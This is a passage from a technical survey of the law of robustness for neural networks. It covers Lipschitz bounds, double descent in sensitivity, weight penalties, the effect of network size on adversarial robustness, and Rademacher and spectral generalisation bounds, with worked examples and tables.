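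Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, cite an estimate that about 3.3 per cent of the labels in the most-cited datasets are wrong. If labels of +1 and −1 have errors at that rate, σ² is 0.13, and ε can't be larger than σ². The number of parameters required for a given Lipschitz constant is proportional to ε², so it is about 60 times lower than for completely random labels.

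The theorem also requires the network to fit the noise. If the true rule is smooth, a network can learn it without fitting the mistaken labels. Its training error is then about σ², so the theorem doesn't apply, and the Lipschitz constant can be low whatever the network's size. Regularisation or early stopping can have this effect. A very small network may be unable to fit the noise, because getting the training error below the noise level at all takes roughly n·ε² parameters, as Wu and colleagues also showed.

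### Bounded weights

If the weights can be arbitrarily large, the rounding in the fourth step produces infinitely many functions, and a single parameter is enough to violate the law. There is an infinite list of functions with Lipschitz constants of at most 2 such that every function of this kind is very close to one on the list. Suppose the parameter is a position in this list. Some position gives a smooth function that fits the labels almost exactly, though the position may be an enormous number. Bubeck and Sellke constructed networks with two hidden layers and unbounded weights that violate the law.

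Husain and Balle (2021), in *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks*, measured the size of a function family differently, by its Rademacher complexity. This is the highest correlation with random +1 and −1 labels that any function in the family can reach, averaged over the labels. The lower it is, the steeper a function in the family must be to fit random labels. For networks with one hidden layer, their lower bound on this steepness is c·√(n/k)/(A·B), where A limits the length of the output weight vector and B limits the length of each neuron's input weight vector.

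For H layers, Husain and Balle limit the sum of the absolute weights into each neuron to B, and the lower bound becomes c·√n/(2B)ᴴ. With B = 2 and 50,000 data points, √n/(2B)ᴴ falls below 1 at four layers. They conclude that depth makes robustness drastically easier to achieve. But a vanishing lower bound only means that this argument no longer rules out deep networks fitting the data smoothly, not that they can do so.

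*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proved the conjecture up to a logarithmic factor for networks with one hidden layer, without limiting the weights. The result holds for ReLU and every other continuous piecewise-linear activation. The proof counts functions by their kinks instead of their weights. If the Lipschitz constant is L, every slope lies between −L and L, so the slope can change by at most 2L at a kink. Kinks along different lines (or, with more inputs, different hyperplanes) can't cancel each other, so L limits the size of each one.

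The three-neuron network can be rewritten as −3·x1 + 6·ReLU(x1) + 4·ReLU(x2). Its slope jumps by 6 where x1 = 0 and by 4 where x2 = 0, both below 2 × 5 = 10. Multiplying a neuron's input weight by a million and dividing its output weight by a million doesn't change either jump. The three neurons produce only two kinks, and Shmalo also proves a version of the law that depends on the number of distinct kinks instead of the number of neurons, so redundant neurons don't loosen it.

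Smooth activations remain a problem for this approach because smoothness doesn't keep the weights bounded. If ψ is smooth, (ψ(x + h) − ψ(x))/h is a network with two neurons. As h shrinks to zero, its output weights grow without limit, while its function converges to the derivative of ψ.

### Isoperimetry

Gaussian inputs and inputs spread evenly over a sphere satisfy isoperimetry. Inputs spread along a line segment of length 1 don't, even in a space with 3,072 dimensions, because a function with a slope of 1 can vary by 1 along the segment rather than by only 0.018.

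Wu and colleagues proved a lower bound of order ε·√(n/p) for any distribution on a bounded region. This bound lacks the factor of √d, so it does not rule out a smooth fit with about n parameters. They point out that networks with about a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly, far fewer than the 150 million expected if a robust fit needed nd parameters.

They also proved a bound of order ε·n^(1/d) that holds for networks of every size. If n points lie in a bounded region of d dimensions, some must be within about n^(−1/d) of each other, and noise gives some of these close neighbours different labels. With 50,000 points, n^(1/d) is 1.004 for d = 3,072, 2.9 for d = 10 and 50,000 for d = 1. A low dimension therefore weakens the argument that robustness requires many parameters, but it also makes it harder for networks of any size to fit noisy labels smoothly.

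Wu and colleagues suggest using less training data, or adding artificial input dimensions, when the dataset is very large relative to its dimension. This advice concerns the Lipschitz constant of a function that fits every noisy label, so it doesn't imply that less data would reduce errors on new inputs under attack. The one-Lipschitz networks in the previous section did better with more data.

Isoperimetry also requires a distribution whose tails are about as thin as a Gaussian's. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, showed that thicker, exponential tails are enough if the network has few enough parameters per data point (the theorem's limit is at most about 16). For larger networks, Peter proved a weaker bound, under which a Lipschitz constant near 1 requires only about n·√d parameters instead of nd. Peter gives an example where this weaker bound is the best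 possible up to a constant factor, but only for extremely large networks.

### CIFAR-10, MNIST and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 1.5 × 10⁸. The table gives the bound for purely random labels of +1 and −1 (ε = 1), leaving out constants and logarithms. The third column assumes that the images behave as if they had only 30 dimensions:

| Parameters | √(nd/p) with d = 3,072 | √(nd/p) with d = 30 | √(n/p), no isoperimetry |
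|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 39 | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| 1 million | 12 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 10 million | 3.9 | 0.4 | 0.07 |
| 150 million | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

A Lipschitz constant of 1 is an extreme requirement on this scale. With pixel values from 0 to 1, CIFAR-10 images typically lie a Euclidean distance of about 14 from their average, a distance that equals 1 in the table's units. If the scores are +1 and −1 and the threshold is 0, a constant of 1 would guarantee a robust radius of 14. Given the distances between images that Huster and colleagues report, a radius of 2.29 is possible for 95 per cent of the images. That radius corresponds to a constant of about 6, for which the formula requires 4 million parameters. The usual test radius of 36/255 corresponds to a constant of about 100, for which the formula requires only 16,000 parameters, fewer than the number of images. On this reading, small size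 alone doesn't explain why networks fail against such small perturbations.

The constants that the table leaves out make the proved bound much weaker. With Peter's explicit constants, the bound for a million parameters is at most about 0.012. This is weaker than the trivial lower bound of 1, which holds for the Lipschitz constant of any function that takes the values −1 and +1 at two inputs of length 1. For CIFAR-10, the law is therefore useful as a statement about how sensitivity might scale with size, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular network is sensitive.

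Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with experiments on MNIST by Mądry and colleagues, in which robust accuracy rose sharply at about 200,000 parameters and was still improving at 3 million. Using MNIST's 60,000 training images and assuming an effective dimension between 15 and 150, instead of the full 784, they estimated that nd was between 10⁶ and 10⁷. That estimate is somewhat above the experimental range, but closer to it than the traditional rule of one parameter per data point. They stressed that the comparison was speculative, since the experiments measured accuracy on new images under attack, with perturbations limited in the maximum norm.

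Bubeck and Sellke applied their law of robustness to ImageNet, which has 14 million images with about 200,000 values each. They assumed that the effective dimension of the images was about a hundred times smaller than the number of values. Under the law, a robust network would then need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, while robustly trained networks at the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹. They suggested that robust ImageNet classifiers might not exist yet simply because networks were too small.

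The prediction depends heavily on the effective dimension. An estimate they cite puts it near 40 for ImageNet rather than 2,000, which makes nd about 560 million. Most robust classifiers train on a subset of 1.28 million images, which lowers nd further, to about 50 million. Networks of that size already existed, so ImageNet doesn't clearly support the suggestion.

### A law for the decisions themselves

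A classifier can be robust even if its Lipschitz constant is large, so von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) proved a law for the average robust radius instead in *The Price of Robustness*. Fawzi and colleagues had used this quantity earlier, and the 2026 paper calls it class stability. It depends only on which classes the classifier predicts, so the law also covers networks with discontinuous scores and transformers, whose scores may have no finite Lipschitz constant.

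Their theorem concerns a finite family of classifiers and uses the natural logarithm of the family's size in place of p. Every network stored on a computer belongs to such a family. A network with P weights of 32 bits each has at most 2^(32P) possible settings, so p is about 22P. Suppose that even the best classifier in the family makes errors on new data at a rate R, and that a classifier's error rate on the training data is below R by at least ε. If p is at least n and the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, its average robust radius is, with high probability, below the larger of two numbers. One is of order √(p/(nd))/ε and the other of order 1/√d, up to a logarithm of 1/ε. (The theorem also has mild conditions on the shape of the input space and of each class's region.)

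When p is close to n, both numbers shrink like 1/√d. For the average radius to be comparable to the size of the inputs, p must be about nd, as in the law for Lipschitz constants. Von Berg and colleagues prove a similar law for networks with real-valued weights, using a measure based on output margins.

This version is more relevant to attacks, because it shows that a typical input is near the decision boundary, not just that the function is steep somewhere. But the bound is loose for accurate families. If the best classifier makes errors on 1 per cent of new inputs, ε is at most 0.01, so the first number is at least a hundred times √(p/(nd)). Even 1/√d corresponds to about 0.25 on the pixel scale for CIFAR-10, while a perturbation of 0.07 was enough to fool the ResNet-56 in the earlier comparison.

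### Large networks can be sensitive too

A network with more than nd parameters escapes the lower bound, but nothing in the law makes it insensitive. Networks with random weights show this clearly. Take an input of length 1 and a hidden layer of k neurons. Draw the input weights independently from the standard normal distribution, and set each output weight at random to 1/√k or −1/√k. With a threshold of 0, the distance to the boundary follows from two estimates:

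- The score typically has a size of about √(1/2), or 0.7.
- About half the neurons are on. Their weight vectors have length about √d, and because their signs are random, the sum of k/2 of them has length about √(k/2)·√d. Dividing by √k gives a gradient of length √(d/2).

The boundary is therefore about √(1/2)/√(d/2) = 1/√d away. A step this short switches few neurons, so the gradient hardly changes. With 3,072 inputs, a perturbation of about 2 per cent of the input's length is enough to reach the boundary, whether the network has a thousand neurons or a billion. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri proved in 2021 that the same happens in random ReLU networks with any fixed number of layers, over a wide range of widths. They attributed this to the networks being very nearly linear, which is also how Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples.

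Some trained networks have the same problem as random ones. In a random-features model, training changes only the output weights, and the hidden weights stay random. Peter reports that Bombari and colleagues (2023) found such models remain sensitive at every size, by the measure they used. Models based on the neural tangent kernel (NTK) can do better. The NTK describes extremely wide networks whose weights barely move during training, so they behave like linear models with fixed features. Bombari and colleagues found that NTK models with an even activation, one that gives the same output for z and −z, reach the law's limit once p is about nd.

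In *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, Hou, Peng and Yang (2026) studied what happens to very wide ReLU networks as training continues. The networks predict a number from an input with d entries between 0 and 1, and they are trained on target values that contain Gaussian noise. An attacker can move each new input by up to r. The adversarial risk is the expected squared difference between the worst resulting prediction and the true value at the original input.

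If training stops at the right time, the risk is of order

r^(2·min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s + d))

where s measures the smoothness of the true function and must exceed d/2. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The first term remains even with unlimited data, because the true function itself changes when the attacker moves the input.

If training continues until the network fits every noisy value, the risk is at least a constant times log(n·rᵈ). This bound grows without limit as more training points come within the attacker's reach, because their number is proportional to n·rᵈ. The network reproduces the noise exactly at each of these points, so an attacker can move the input to the one with the largest error. Among 100 Gaussian errors, the largest is typically about 2.5 standard deviations, and among 10,000 it is about 3.9. If the noise had a fixed maximum, this argument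 would give only a constant lower bound.

In experiments by Hou and colleagues, adversarial risk fell and then rose during training, both on artificial data and on medical data from patients with diabetes. A network with 100,000 hidden neurons, trained on ten points, ended up with sharp spikes at the noisy ones.

The argument about nearby training points applies to any function that fits the noise exactly, so great width neither causes this failure nor prevents it. Wu and colleagues' bound of n^(1/d) is consistent with this, since it also grows with the amount of data n in a fixed dimension d, whatever the network's size.

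The theorem also assumes that an attacker can reach many training points from a typical input. This is realistic for inputs with a few dimensions but not for photographs. Most CIFAR-10 images are much farther from every image of another class than the perturbations in the previous section could move them.

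## Size, weight norms and sensitivity in trained networks

The law of robustness limits how smoothly a network of a given size can fit noisy labels. But a network that can fit the data smoothly can usually fit them with steeper functions too, so the law doesn't determine which function training will produce. Researchers have therefore trained networks of many sizes and measured their sensitivity.

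### Slopes around test images

In 2018, Novak and colleagues trained thousands of image classifiers to test whether sensitivity predicts accuracy on new images. The networks were fully connected, meaning every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. They had up to 65 layers and up to 65,536 neurons per layer, and they differed in activation function, initial weights and training procedure. On CIFAR-10, the researchers compared 2,160 networks that classified every training image correctly. The network with the most parameters did best on new images, although it was about 10,000 times larger than the smallest one that could fit the training data.

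Sensitivity here means the norm of the Jacobian of the class probabilities with respect to the input, averaged over test images. On all four datasets tested, networks with lower Jacobian norms tended to have smaller gaps between training and test accuracy. The number of activation-pattern changes did not predict the gap across networks of different sizes, because larger networks have more neurons that can switch.

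The researchers also trained pairs of networks that differed in only one respect. Four changes tended to increase both the gap and the Jacobian norm: replacing the true labels with random ones, leaving out shifted copies of the training images, replacing ReLU with an activation that levels off at both ends, and using the whole training set at every step instead of small random batches.

Sensitivity also varied across a single network's input space. In a network trained on MNIST, the Jacobian norm dropped sharply as an input approached a training digit but stayed about the same along random paths far from any digit. An average over test images therefore reflects sensitivity in some of the flattest parts of the function.

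Part of the Jacobian norm's correlation with accuracy may come from the network's confidence instead of the slope of its scores. Where a network is confident, its probabilities barely respond to the input, even if its answer is wrong, as in the earlier example with scores multiplied by ten. Novak and colleagues found some misclassified images with Jacobian norms far below those of correctly classified ones. They also found that the Jacobian of the scores predicted test performance less well than the Jacobian of the probabilities. Their measure averages over directions, so it doesn't show how the networks would perform under adversarial attack.

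### Double descent

As network size increases, error on new data often falls, rises to a peak and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The peak comes near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which the network can fit all its training data.

In 2023, two groups found that sensitivity peaks there too. Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and computed the Jacobian norm of the scores at the training images. The largest of these norms is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. The table gives it for one run at each width (the number of channels in the first layer), with parameter counts worked out from their description of the network. For the last column, an attack first moved each image by up to 0.5 in Euclidean length:

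| Width | Parameters | Largest Jacobian norm, training images | Largest Jacobian norm, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 | 148 | 140 |
| 7 | 19,000 | 634 | 658 |
| 10 | 39,000 | 756 | 739 |
| 20 | 153,000 | 172 | 173 |
| 30 | 343,000 | 124 | 129 |
| 40 | 609,000 | 106 | 102 |

The norm rises fivefold between widths 5 and 10, then falls sevenfold between widths 10 and 40. Khromov and Singh found similar peaks in fully connected networks and vision transformers, and on other datasets. But in fully connected networks on one small dataset, the product bound and the test error both started to rise again at the largest widths.

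Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, trained convolutional networks and ResNet-18s at widths from 1 to 64, without weight decay or other explicit regularisation. With 20 per cent of the CIFAR-10 labels randomised, the convolutional networks could fit the training data from width 14 and the ResNets from width 5. The researchers measured the root mean square of the Jacobian norms over the training images, rather than the largest norm. Both this measure and the product bound peaked near the threshold width for fitting the data. The norms followed the same pattern at test images and even at random noise, so the extra smoothness of large networks is not confined to the training points.

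A small example shows how such a peak can arise. Suppose we fit polynomials to the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 with labels 0, 1, 0 and 1. With three coefficients, the best fit is a straight line with a slope of 0.2, which misses every label. With four coefficients, exactly one polynomial fits all the labels, and its slope reaches 3.3 at both ends. With many more coefficients, infinitely many polynomials fit, and the steepest slope of some is only slightly above 1, the lowest possible for these points. Extra capacity makes a smooth fit possible but doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

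Gamba and colleagues suggest how training might do so. A change in the input and a change in the first layer's weights both reach the output through the totals of the first layer's neurons. This leads to an inequality at every nonzero input x:

length of input gradient ≤ (‖W₁‖ / ‖x‖) × length of weight gradient

Here W₁ is the first layer's weight matrix, and the weight gradient is the gradient of the output with respect to W₁. In the three-neuron network at (2, 2), W₁ has norm 4.24, x has length 2.83 and the weight gradient has length 4. The right-hand side is therefore 6, while the input gradient has length 5.

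Training with small random batches makes the weights fluctuate, and they tend to settle where these fluctuations hardly change the loss. A version of the inequality for the loss implies that the loss is then also fairly insensitive to the input. Gamba and colleagues found that the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights peaks near the interpolation threshold. The distance that most layers' weights move from their initial values also peaks there. These findings fit the explanation but don't prove it, because the inequality gives only an upper limit, and these quantities may share some other cause.

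To see how much the result depends on chance, Khromov and Singh trained the same networks from different random initial weights on MNIST1D, a small dataset of 40-value signals in ten classes. The outputs of different runs disagreed most near the threshold. The error of their average output hardly changed with width, so the peak in test error came almost entirely from this disagreement. Limiting the layers' norms during training reduced the peaks in both error and sensitivity.

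### Noisy labels

Khromov and Singh also trained convolutional networks of 15 widths on CIFAR-10 with between 0 and 100 per cent of the labels shuffled. At every level of shuffling, the largest Jacobian norm rose and then fell as the networks grew wider. The peak moved to wider networks as more labels were shuffled, because fitting more wrong labels takes more parameters.

At a fixed width, sensitivity rose with label noise while the network could still memorise the wrong labels, then fell once there were too many. Low sensitivity can mean that a network has learned almost nothing. For example, if labels of +1 and −1 are completely random and a network can't memorise them, its best output under squared error is 0 everywhere, which gives a Lipschitz constant of 0.

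The widest networks could fit completely random labels, and they did so more smoothly than narrower ones. This agrees in direction with the law of robustness.

### Growth during training

Sensitivity usually increases during training. Khromov and Singh followed two networks with one hidden layer on MNIST1D, averaging over four runs:

| Width | Growth of largest Jacobian norm | Growth of product bound |
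|---|---|---|
| 256 | 63 times | 66 times |
| 65,536 | 40 times | 10 times |

This doesn't mean that training makes a network's answers 63 times more fragile, because an untrained network's output is nearly constant and has to become steeper to separate the classes at all. These networks were also trained with the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the probability given to the right label. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up all its scores lowers this loss further and raises the Lipschitz constant without moving the decision boundary.

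Training with squared error helps separate scaling from a real change of shape, because each score has a fixed target of 0 or 1. Khromov and Singh found that sensitivity also grew during training with this loss, and that it showed double descent as width increased. The effect of width is therefore not just an effect of larger scores. A network that reaches these targets has a margin of about 1 at every training input, so a smaller Lipschitz constant guarantees a larger minimum distance from those inputs to the decision boundary.

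Sensitivity changes during training, which makes it harder to compare networks of different sizes. In one run at width 256, the largest Jacobian norm was 0.37 before training, 9.9 after 10,000 passes through the data and 19.4 after 50,000. Gamba and colleagues found that networks much smaller than the threshold soon stopped changing, while large ones fitted the data quickly and then became more sensitive only slowly. Near the threshold, sensitivity kept rising as long as training reduced the error, so the height of the peak depends on when training stops.

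The optimisation algorithm also matters. Khromov and Singh compared ordinary stochastic gradient descent with Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. Adam produced much higher Lipschitz bounds, even though both methods started with the same learning rate and ran until the gradient of the loss was small. Adam also moved the weights farther from their initial values, which agrees with Gamba and colleagues' observation about distance.

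### How far to trust sampled slopes

All these results rely on slopes at sampled inputs or on the product bound. For one ResNet50, Khromov and Singh's two bounds were some 40 orders of magnitude apart, and the product bound was already about 10²⁷ before training. They argue that the lower bound is close to the effective Lipschitz constant, the largest slope near the data.

Their clearest check used the small three-class network described earlier. The largest Jacobian norm at the training points was only 6 per cent below the largest among a million points spread over the square. The network was steepest near the decision boundary, which ran close to the training points. With only two inputs, a million points can cover the square with a spacing of about 0.01, but no sample could cover the space of photographs nearly as well.

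For larger networks, they looked for steeper places in more targeted ways. They took the 1,000 ImageNet images with the highest Jacobian norms in a ResNet18 and computed the norm at a million weighted averages of these images. The norms shifted upwards by less than a factor of 2. The attacked images in the table above also gave almost the same maxima as the originals.

The maximum depends on the number of samples. Random samples of 50,000 ImageNet images gave a maximum of 220 on average, and 200,000 images gave 249, still 11 per cent below the value for the full training set. Each doubling of the sample added about 5 percentage points, so even the full training set may not be large enough.

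The exact Lipschitz constants that Jordan and Dimakis computed for small networks were, on average, 1.5 to 1.7 times as large as the largest of 1,000 sampled gradients. Sampling at the data points gave a similar error in Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer network.

These errors couldn't produce the sevenfold fall between widths 10 and 40 unless they were much larger for the wider networks. The lower bound is therefore good evidence that networks differ greatly in how steep they are near the data, but weak evidence about the constant over all possible inputs. All the checks on large networks also use samples, so they could all miss the same narrow, steep stretch.

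### Width, depth and the amount of data

Adding layers can increase sensitivity more than adding neurons to each layer. Jordan and Dimakis trained small networks on 300 points in a square and computed their exact Lipschitz constants over that square. Widening two hidden layers raised the constant only slightly, while adding layers of 20 neurons made it grow roughly exponentially with depth.

Khromov and Singh found a similar effect of depth on MNIST1D with layers of 64 neurons. From two hidden layers on, doubling the depth multiplied the largest Jacobian norm by about 4 and the product bound by about 10. They describe the growth as a power law, but they trained networks of only five depths, too few to tell a power law from an exponential. Depth had a weaker effect in Scaman and Virmaux's networks, so the size of the effect depends on the task.

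Before training, doubling the depth of Khromov and Singh's networks divided the largest Jacobian norm by nearly 6, so experiments on untrained networks would have suggested that depth reduces sensitivity. After training, the deeper networks were more sensitive than the shallower ones. Theories that treat a trained network as a slightly adjusted version of its random starting point would miss this reversal.

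The slight rise in sensitivity with width that Jordan and Dimakis found doesn't contradict the fall that the 2023 studies found beyond the interpolation threshold. Jordan and Dimakis used an exact method, which can handle only small networks. They also gave random labels to ten randomly chosen points and gave every other point the label of the nearest of these ten, which left little noise for a wide network to smooth over.

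More training data also made the functions steeper. When Khromov and Singh trained networks of width 256 on 100 to 4,000 examples from MNIST1D, the largest Jacobian norm grew by a factor of about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in data. More examples give the network more distinctions to fit. More data usually improves accuracy too, so when two networks are trained on different amounts of data, the one with the larger Lipschitz constant may be the more accurate.

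### Weight penalties

The product bound suggests that penalising large weights during training could reduce sensitivity. Jordan and Dimakis tested this in 2020 on networks with two inputs and hidden layers of 20, 40 and 20 neurons, trained on 256 points in two classes. They computed the exact Lipschitz constant over the unit square every 25 passes through the data and compared four kinds of training: no penalty, a penalty on absolute weights, a penalty on squared weights, and adversarial training with one-step attacks of size 0.1. They set the penalties so that training accuracy did not suffer.

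Penalising squared weights, as weight decay does, gave a higher Lipschitz constant than training with no penalty. Adversarial training gave the lowest. The constants are exact, so a loose bound can't explain the result, but the experiment covered only one small architecture and one artificial dataset.

Later evidence suggests the opposite. Khromov and Singh trained ResNet20s on CIFAR-10 with eight strengths of weight decay and found that stronger decay generally lowered the largest Jacobian norm. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, also lowered it. The two studies differ in dataset, architecture and training method, and Khromov and Singh's figures are only lower bounds. Weight decay therefore has no fixed effect on sensitivity.

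A penalty that makes a network flatter may not make it harder to attack, because the margins can shrink too. Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, therefore measured robust accuracy. They trained four image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with ordinary weight decay, singular value clipping (which caps how far a layer can stretch any direction) and two versions of a method they call norm decay. One version penalises the largest sum of absolute weights in any column of a layer's matrix, and the other penalises the largest sum in any row. They tried each method at four strengths.

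The table gives robust accuracy, in per cent, when each pixel value could change by up to 1/255. The middle columns show each method at its strongest setting, and the last shows the best result from all 16 combinations of method and strength:

| Network | No penalty | Weight decay | Clipping | Norm decay, columns | Norm decay, rows | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2 | 56.3 | 48.8 | 56.5 | 56.9 | 62.5 |
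| ResNet-18 | 37.0 | 28.2 | 35.2 | 24.5 | 20.0 | 43.2 |
| SENet-18 | 35.7 | 23.5 | 30.5 | 33.6 | 28.6 | 38.2 |
| RegNetX-200MF | 34.8 | 23.7 | 27.7 | 29.2 | 23.2 | 34.3 |

The strongest weight decay reduced robust accuracy in all 16 cases. Milder settings sometimes helped, although picking the best of 16 after the fact exaggerates the benefit. The strongest weight decay also raised accuracy on unaltered images for all four networks, so a method that improves accuracy on such images can still make attacks easier.

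Liang and Huang then trained the same four architectures with three forms of adversarial training. These networks were much more robust, but their layer norms were at least as large as those of ordinary networks, and especially large in the ResNet and the SENet. Liang and Huang conclude that robustness depends on slopes near the data, not on layer norms. They didn't measure those slopes, but the exact constants computed by Jordan and Dimakis support this view, since adversarial training lowered those constants the most.

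Layer norms are a particularly poor guide to sensitivity in networks with batch normalisation, which most ResNets use. Batch normalisation divides each channel's values by their standard deviation over a batch of examples. Dividing the preceding weights by ten also divides this standard deviation by ten, so the function stays practically the same. A penalty on the norms can therefore shrink them a lot without making the network any less sensitive to its input.

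### Robust accuracy and size

Studies have found conflicting effects of network size on resistance to attacks. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (Gupta, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reviews work on both sides. One study found that networks with fewer neurons respond less to small perturbations. Others found that wider networks are more robust, but tested them only with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly follows the gradient and keeps the perturbation within a size limit. If gradient attacks fail more often on large networks, those networks would only appear more robust.

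Gupta and colleagues tested this possibility by scaling network architectures to ten sizes, from too small to fit the data to much larger than necessary, and training them all in the standard way. They attacked each network with PGD at increasing perturbation limits. As safeguards, they then ran automatic checks for known ways gradient attacks fail, as well as AutoAttack, which combines three gradient-based attacks with a random search that uses no gradients and so isn't affected by gradient masking.

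The larger networks were still more robust, and the checks found no known failure of the attacks. Weak attacks are therefore unlikely to explain the advantage of size, although the attacks could have failed in some unknown way. The larger networks' robustness also agrees with the finding that slopes near the data decrease beyond the interpolation threshold.

Part of the advantage may come from better accuracy on unaltered images. Gupta and colleagues compare networks by the area under a curve of error rate against perturbation size, and this curve starts at the error rate on unaltered images. Suppose one network misclassifies 10 per cent of unaltered images and another misclassifies 20 per cent. If an attack adds 30 percentage points to both error rates, the first network still has the smaller area. Comparing robust radii on images that both networks classify correctly would remove this effect.

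Any advantage from size is also small compared with the effect of adversarial training. Liang and Huang limited perturbations to 1/255 because their networks with norm penalties had almost no robust accuracy at 4/255. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, failed almost completely at 8/255 without a defence. At the same limit, the network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained adversarially still classified most CIFAR-10 images correctly.

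Size matters for another reason in adversarial training, because the network has to fit a whole neighbourhood around every training image. This is consistent with the sharp rise in robust accuracy with size in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST experiments. However, Hu and colleagues' results with certified networks on CIFAR-10 suggest that larger networks can't make up for a lack of data. Bartoldson and colleagues also used a very large set of generated images, so we can't credit their result to size alone.

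There is less evidence for language models. Gamba and colleagues saw a similar pattern of sensitivity in transformers trained to translate, but they measured average slopes, not resistance to attacks. An attacker usually has to replace whole tokens in a text, so no perturbation limit corresponds directly to 8/255. Larger language models have often also been trained on more text and given different safety training, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

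### Measures that predict robustness after adversarial training

Adversarially trained networks often do much worse under attack on new images than on their training images. The difference between the two error rates is the robust generalisation gap. In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) ran a large comparison of measures that might predict this gap, including margins, the smoothness of the function and the flatness of the loss. They wanted to know whether relationships found in one setting hold in others.

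*Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024) reports that this comparison and earlier work often found strong negative correlations between the robust generalisation gap and measures of margin and smoothness. The paper concludes that, past some point, larger margins and smoother functions may go with worse robust generalisation. This follows only if higher values of the measures should predict a larger gap, as with an inverse margin, because a negative correlation then means that the gap shrinks when it should grow.

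A network with a small gap can be less robust than one with a large gap. If one network misclassifies 50 per cent of training images and 55 per cent of new images under attack, and another misclassifies 5 and 45 per cent, the first has the smaller gap (5 percentage points against 40), but the second is more robust on new images. A very smooth network may have a small gap only because it fits the attacked training images badly.

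Sensitivity to input perturbations may also be related to flatness, meaning how little the loss changes when the weights are perturbed. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) perturbed the weights of adversarially trained networks and measured how much the loss under attack increased. They scaled the perturbations so that rescaling a network's weights would not affect the result. Networks with flatter losses tended to do better under attack on new images. The pattern held for several variants of adversarial training and for simple additions such as weight decay and deliberately noisy labels.

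The loss also became much less flat during a single training run, as the networks began to overfit to the attacked training images. Stutz and colleagues found that stopping early left the network at a flatter point. Training time can therefore change robust accuracy even when the architecture and data stay the same, so a comparison of network sizes should report when training stopped.

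## Bounds on error under attack for unseen inputs

A network's sensitivity does not by itself determine whether its robustness generalises to new inputs. Its Lipschitz constant depends only on the function it computes. The robust generalisation gap, the difference between error under attack on new inputs and on training inputs, also depends on the labels and on which examples were in the training set. A network's output could stay constant near every training image, and the network could still misclassify most new images.

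The gap is often large. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, cite an adversarially trained ResNet that classified about 96 per cent of attacked CIFAR-10 training images correctly, but only 47 per cent of attacked test images. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, trained VGG-19, another image classifier, on CIFAR-10 in two ways and attacked it with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value:

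| Training | Images | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unaltered | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45 |
| Ordinary | Attacked | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Adversarial | Unaltered | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34 |
| Adversarial | Attacked | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90 |

The ordinary network has no gap between training and test error under attack because it misclassifies every attacked image in both sets. A bound on this gap is therefore useful only if the training error under attack is also low.

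### Fitting random labels

Rademacher complexity, which Husain and Balle used in their law of robustness, measures how well a family of functions can fit random labels. If each training input xᵢ gets a random label σᵢ of +1 or −1, the complexity of a family of functions h is

R = average of max over h of (1/n)·Σ σᵢ·h(xᵢ)

For example, take the linear functions w·x whose weight vector has length at most 1. The best w points along the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, so R is the average length of that sum divided by n. For the inputs (3, 0) and (0, 4), the sum always has length 5, so R is 5/2 = 2.5. If both inputs are (3, 0), no function can give them different labels. The sum then has length 6 when the labels match and 0 when they differ, each half the time, so R is only 1.5.

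A family that fits random labels well might also fit the real ones by luck. A standard theorem makes this precise for any loss between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the family satisfies

loss on new inputs ≤ loss on training inputs + 2R + 3·√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

where R is now the complexity of the family of losses. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the last term is only about 0.02, so R decides whether the bound is useful. If some network in the family can fit every possible labelling of the training inputs, R is 1/2 for error rates. The bound is then at least 1, which is true of any error rate. Large networks can do this, so a useful bound has to take into account more than their size.

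### The spectral margin bound

Bartlett and colleagues use the weights and the margins. A margin here is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, so it is negative when the network is wrong. For inputs of length at most B, and leaving out constants, logarithms and a small term for bad luck, their bound is

error on new inputs ≤ (share of training inputs with margin below γ) + B·S/(γ·√n)

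The spectral complexity S is the product bound times a correction:

S = (‖W₁‖ · … · ‖W_K‖) · (Σ (bᵢ/‖Wᵢ‖)^(2/3))^(3/2)

where bᵢ is the sum of the lengths of the input weight vectors of all neurons in layer i. The correction is larger when many neurons in a layer have sizeable weights. A higher γ makes the last term smaller but counts more training inputs as errors.

In the three-neuron network, the hidden layer has b = 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 and spectral norm 4.24. The output layer's b and spectral norm are both √3. The correction is 4.6, so S is 7.35 × 4.6, or about 34. With B = 3 and γ = 2, the last term is 51/√n. Bringing it below 0.1 for this 13-parameter network would take about 260,000 examples.

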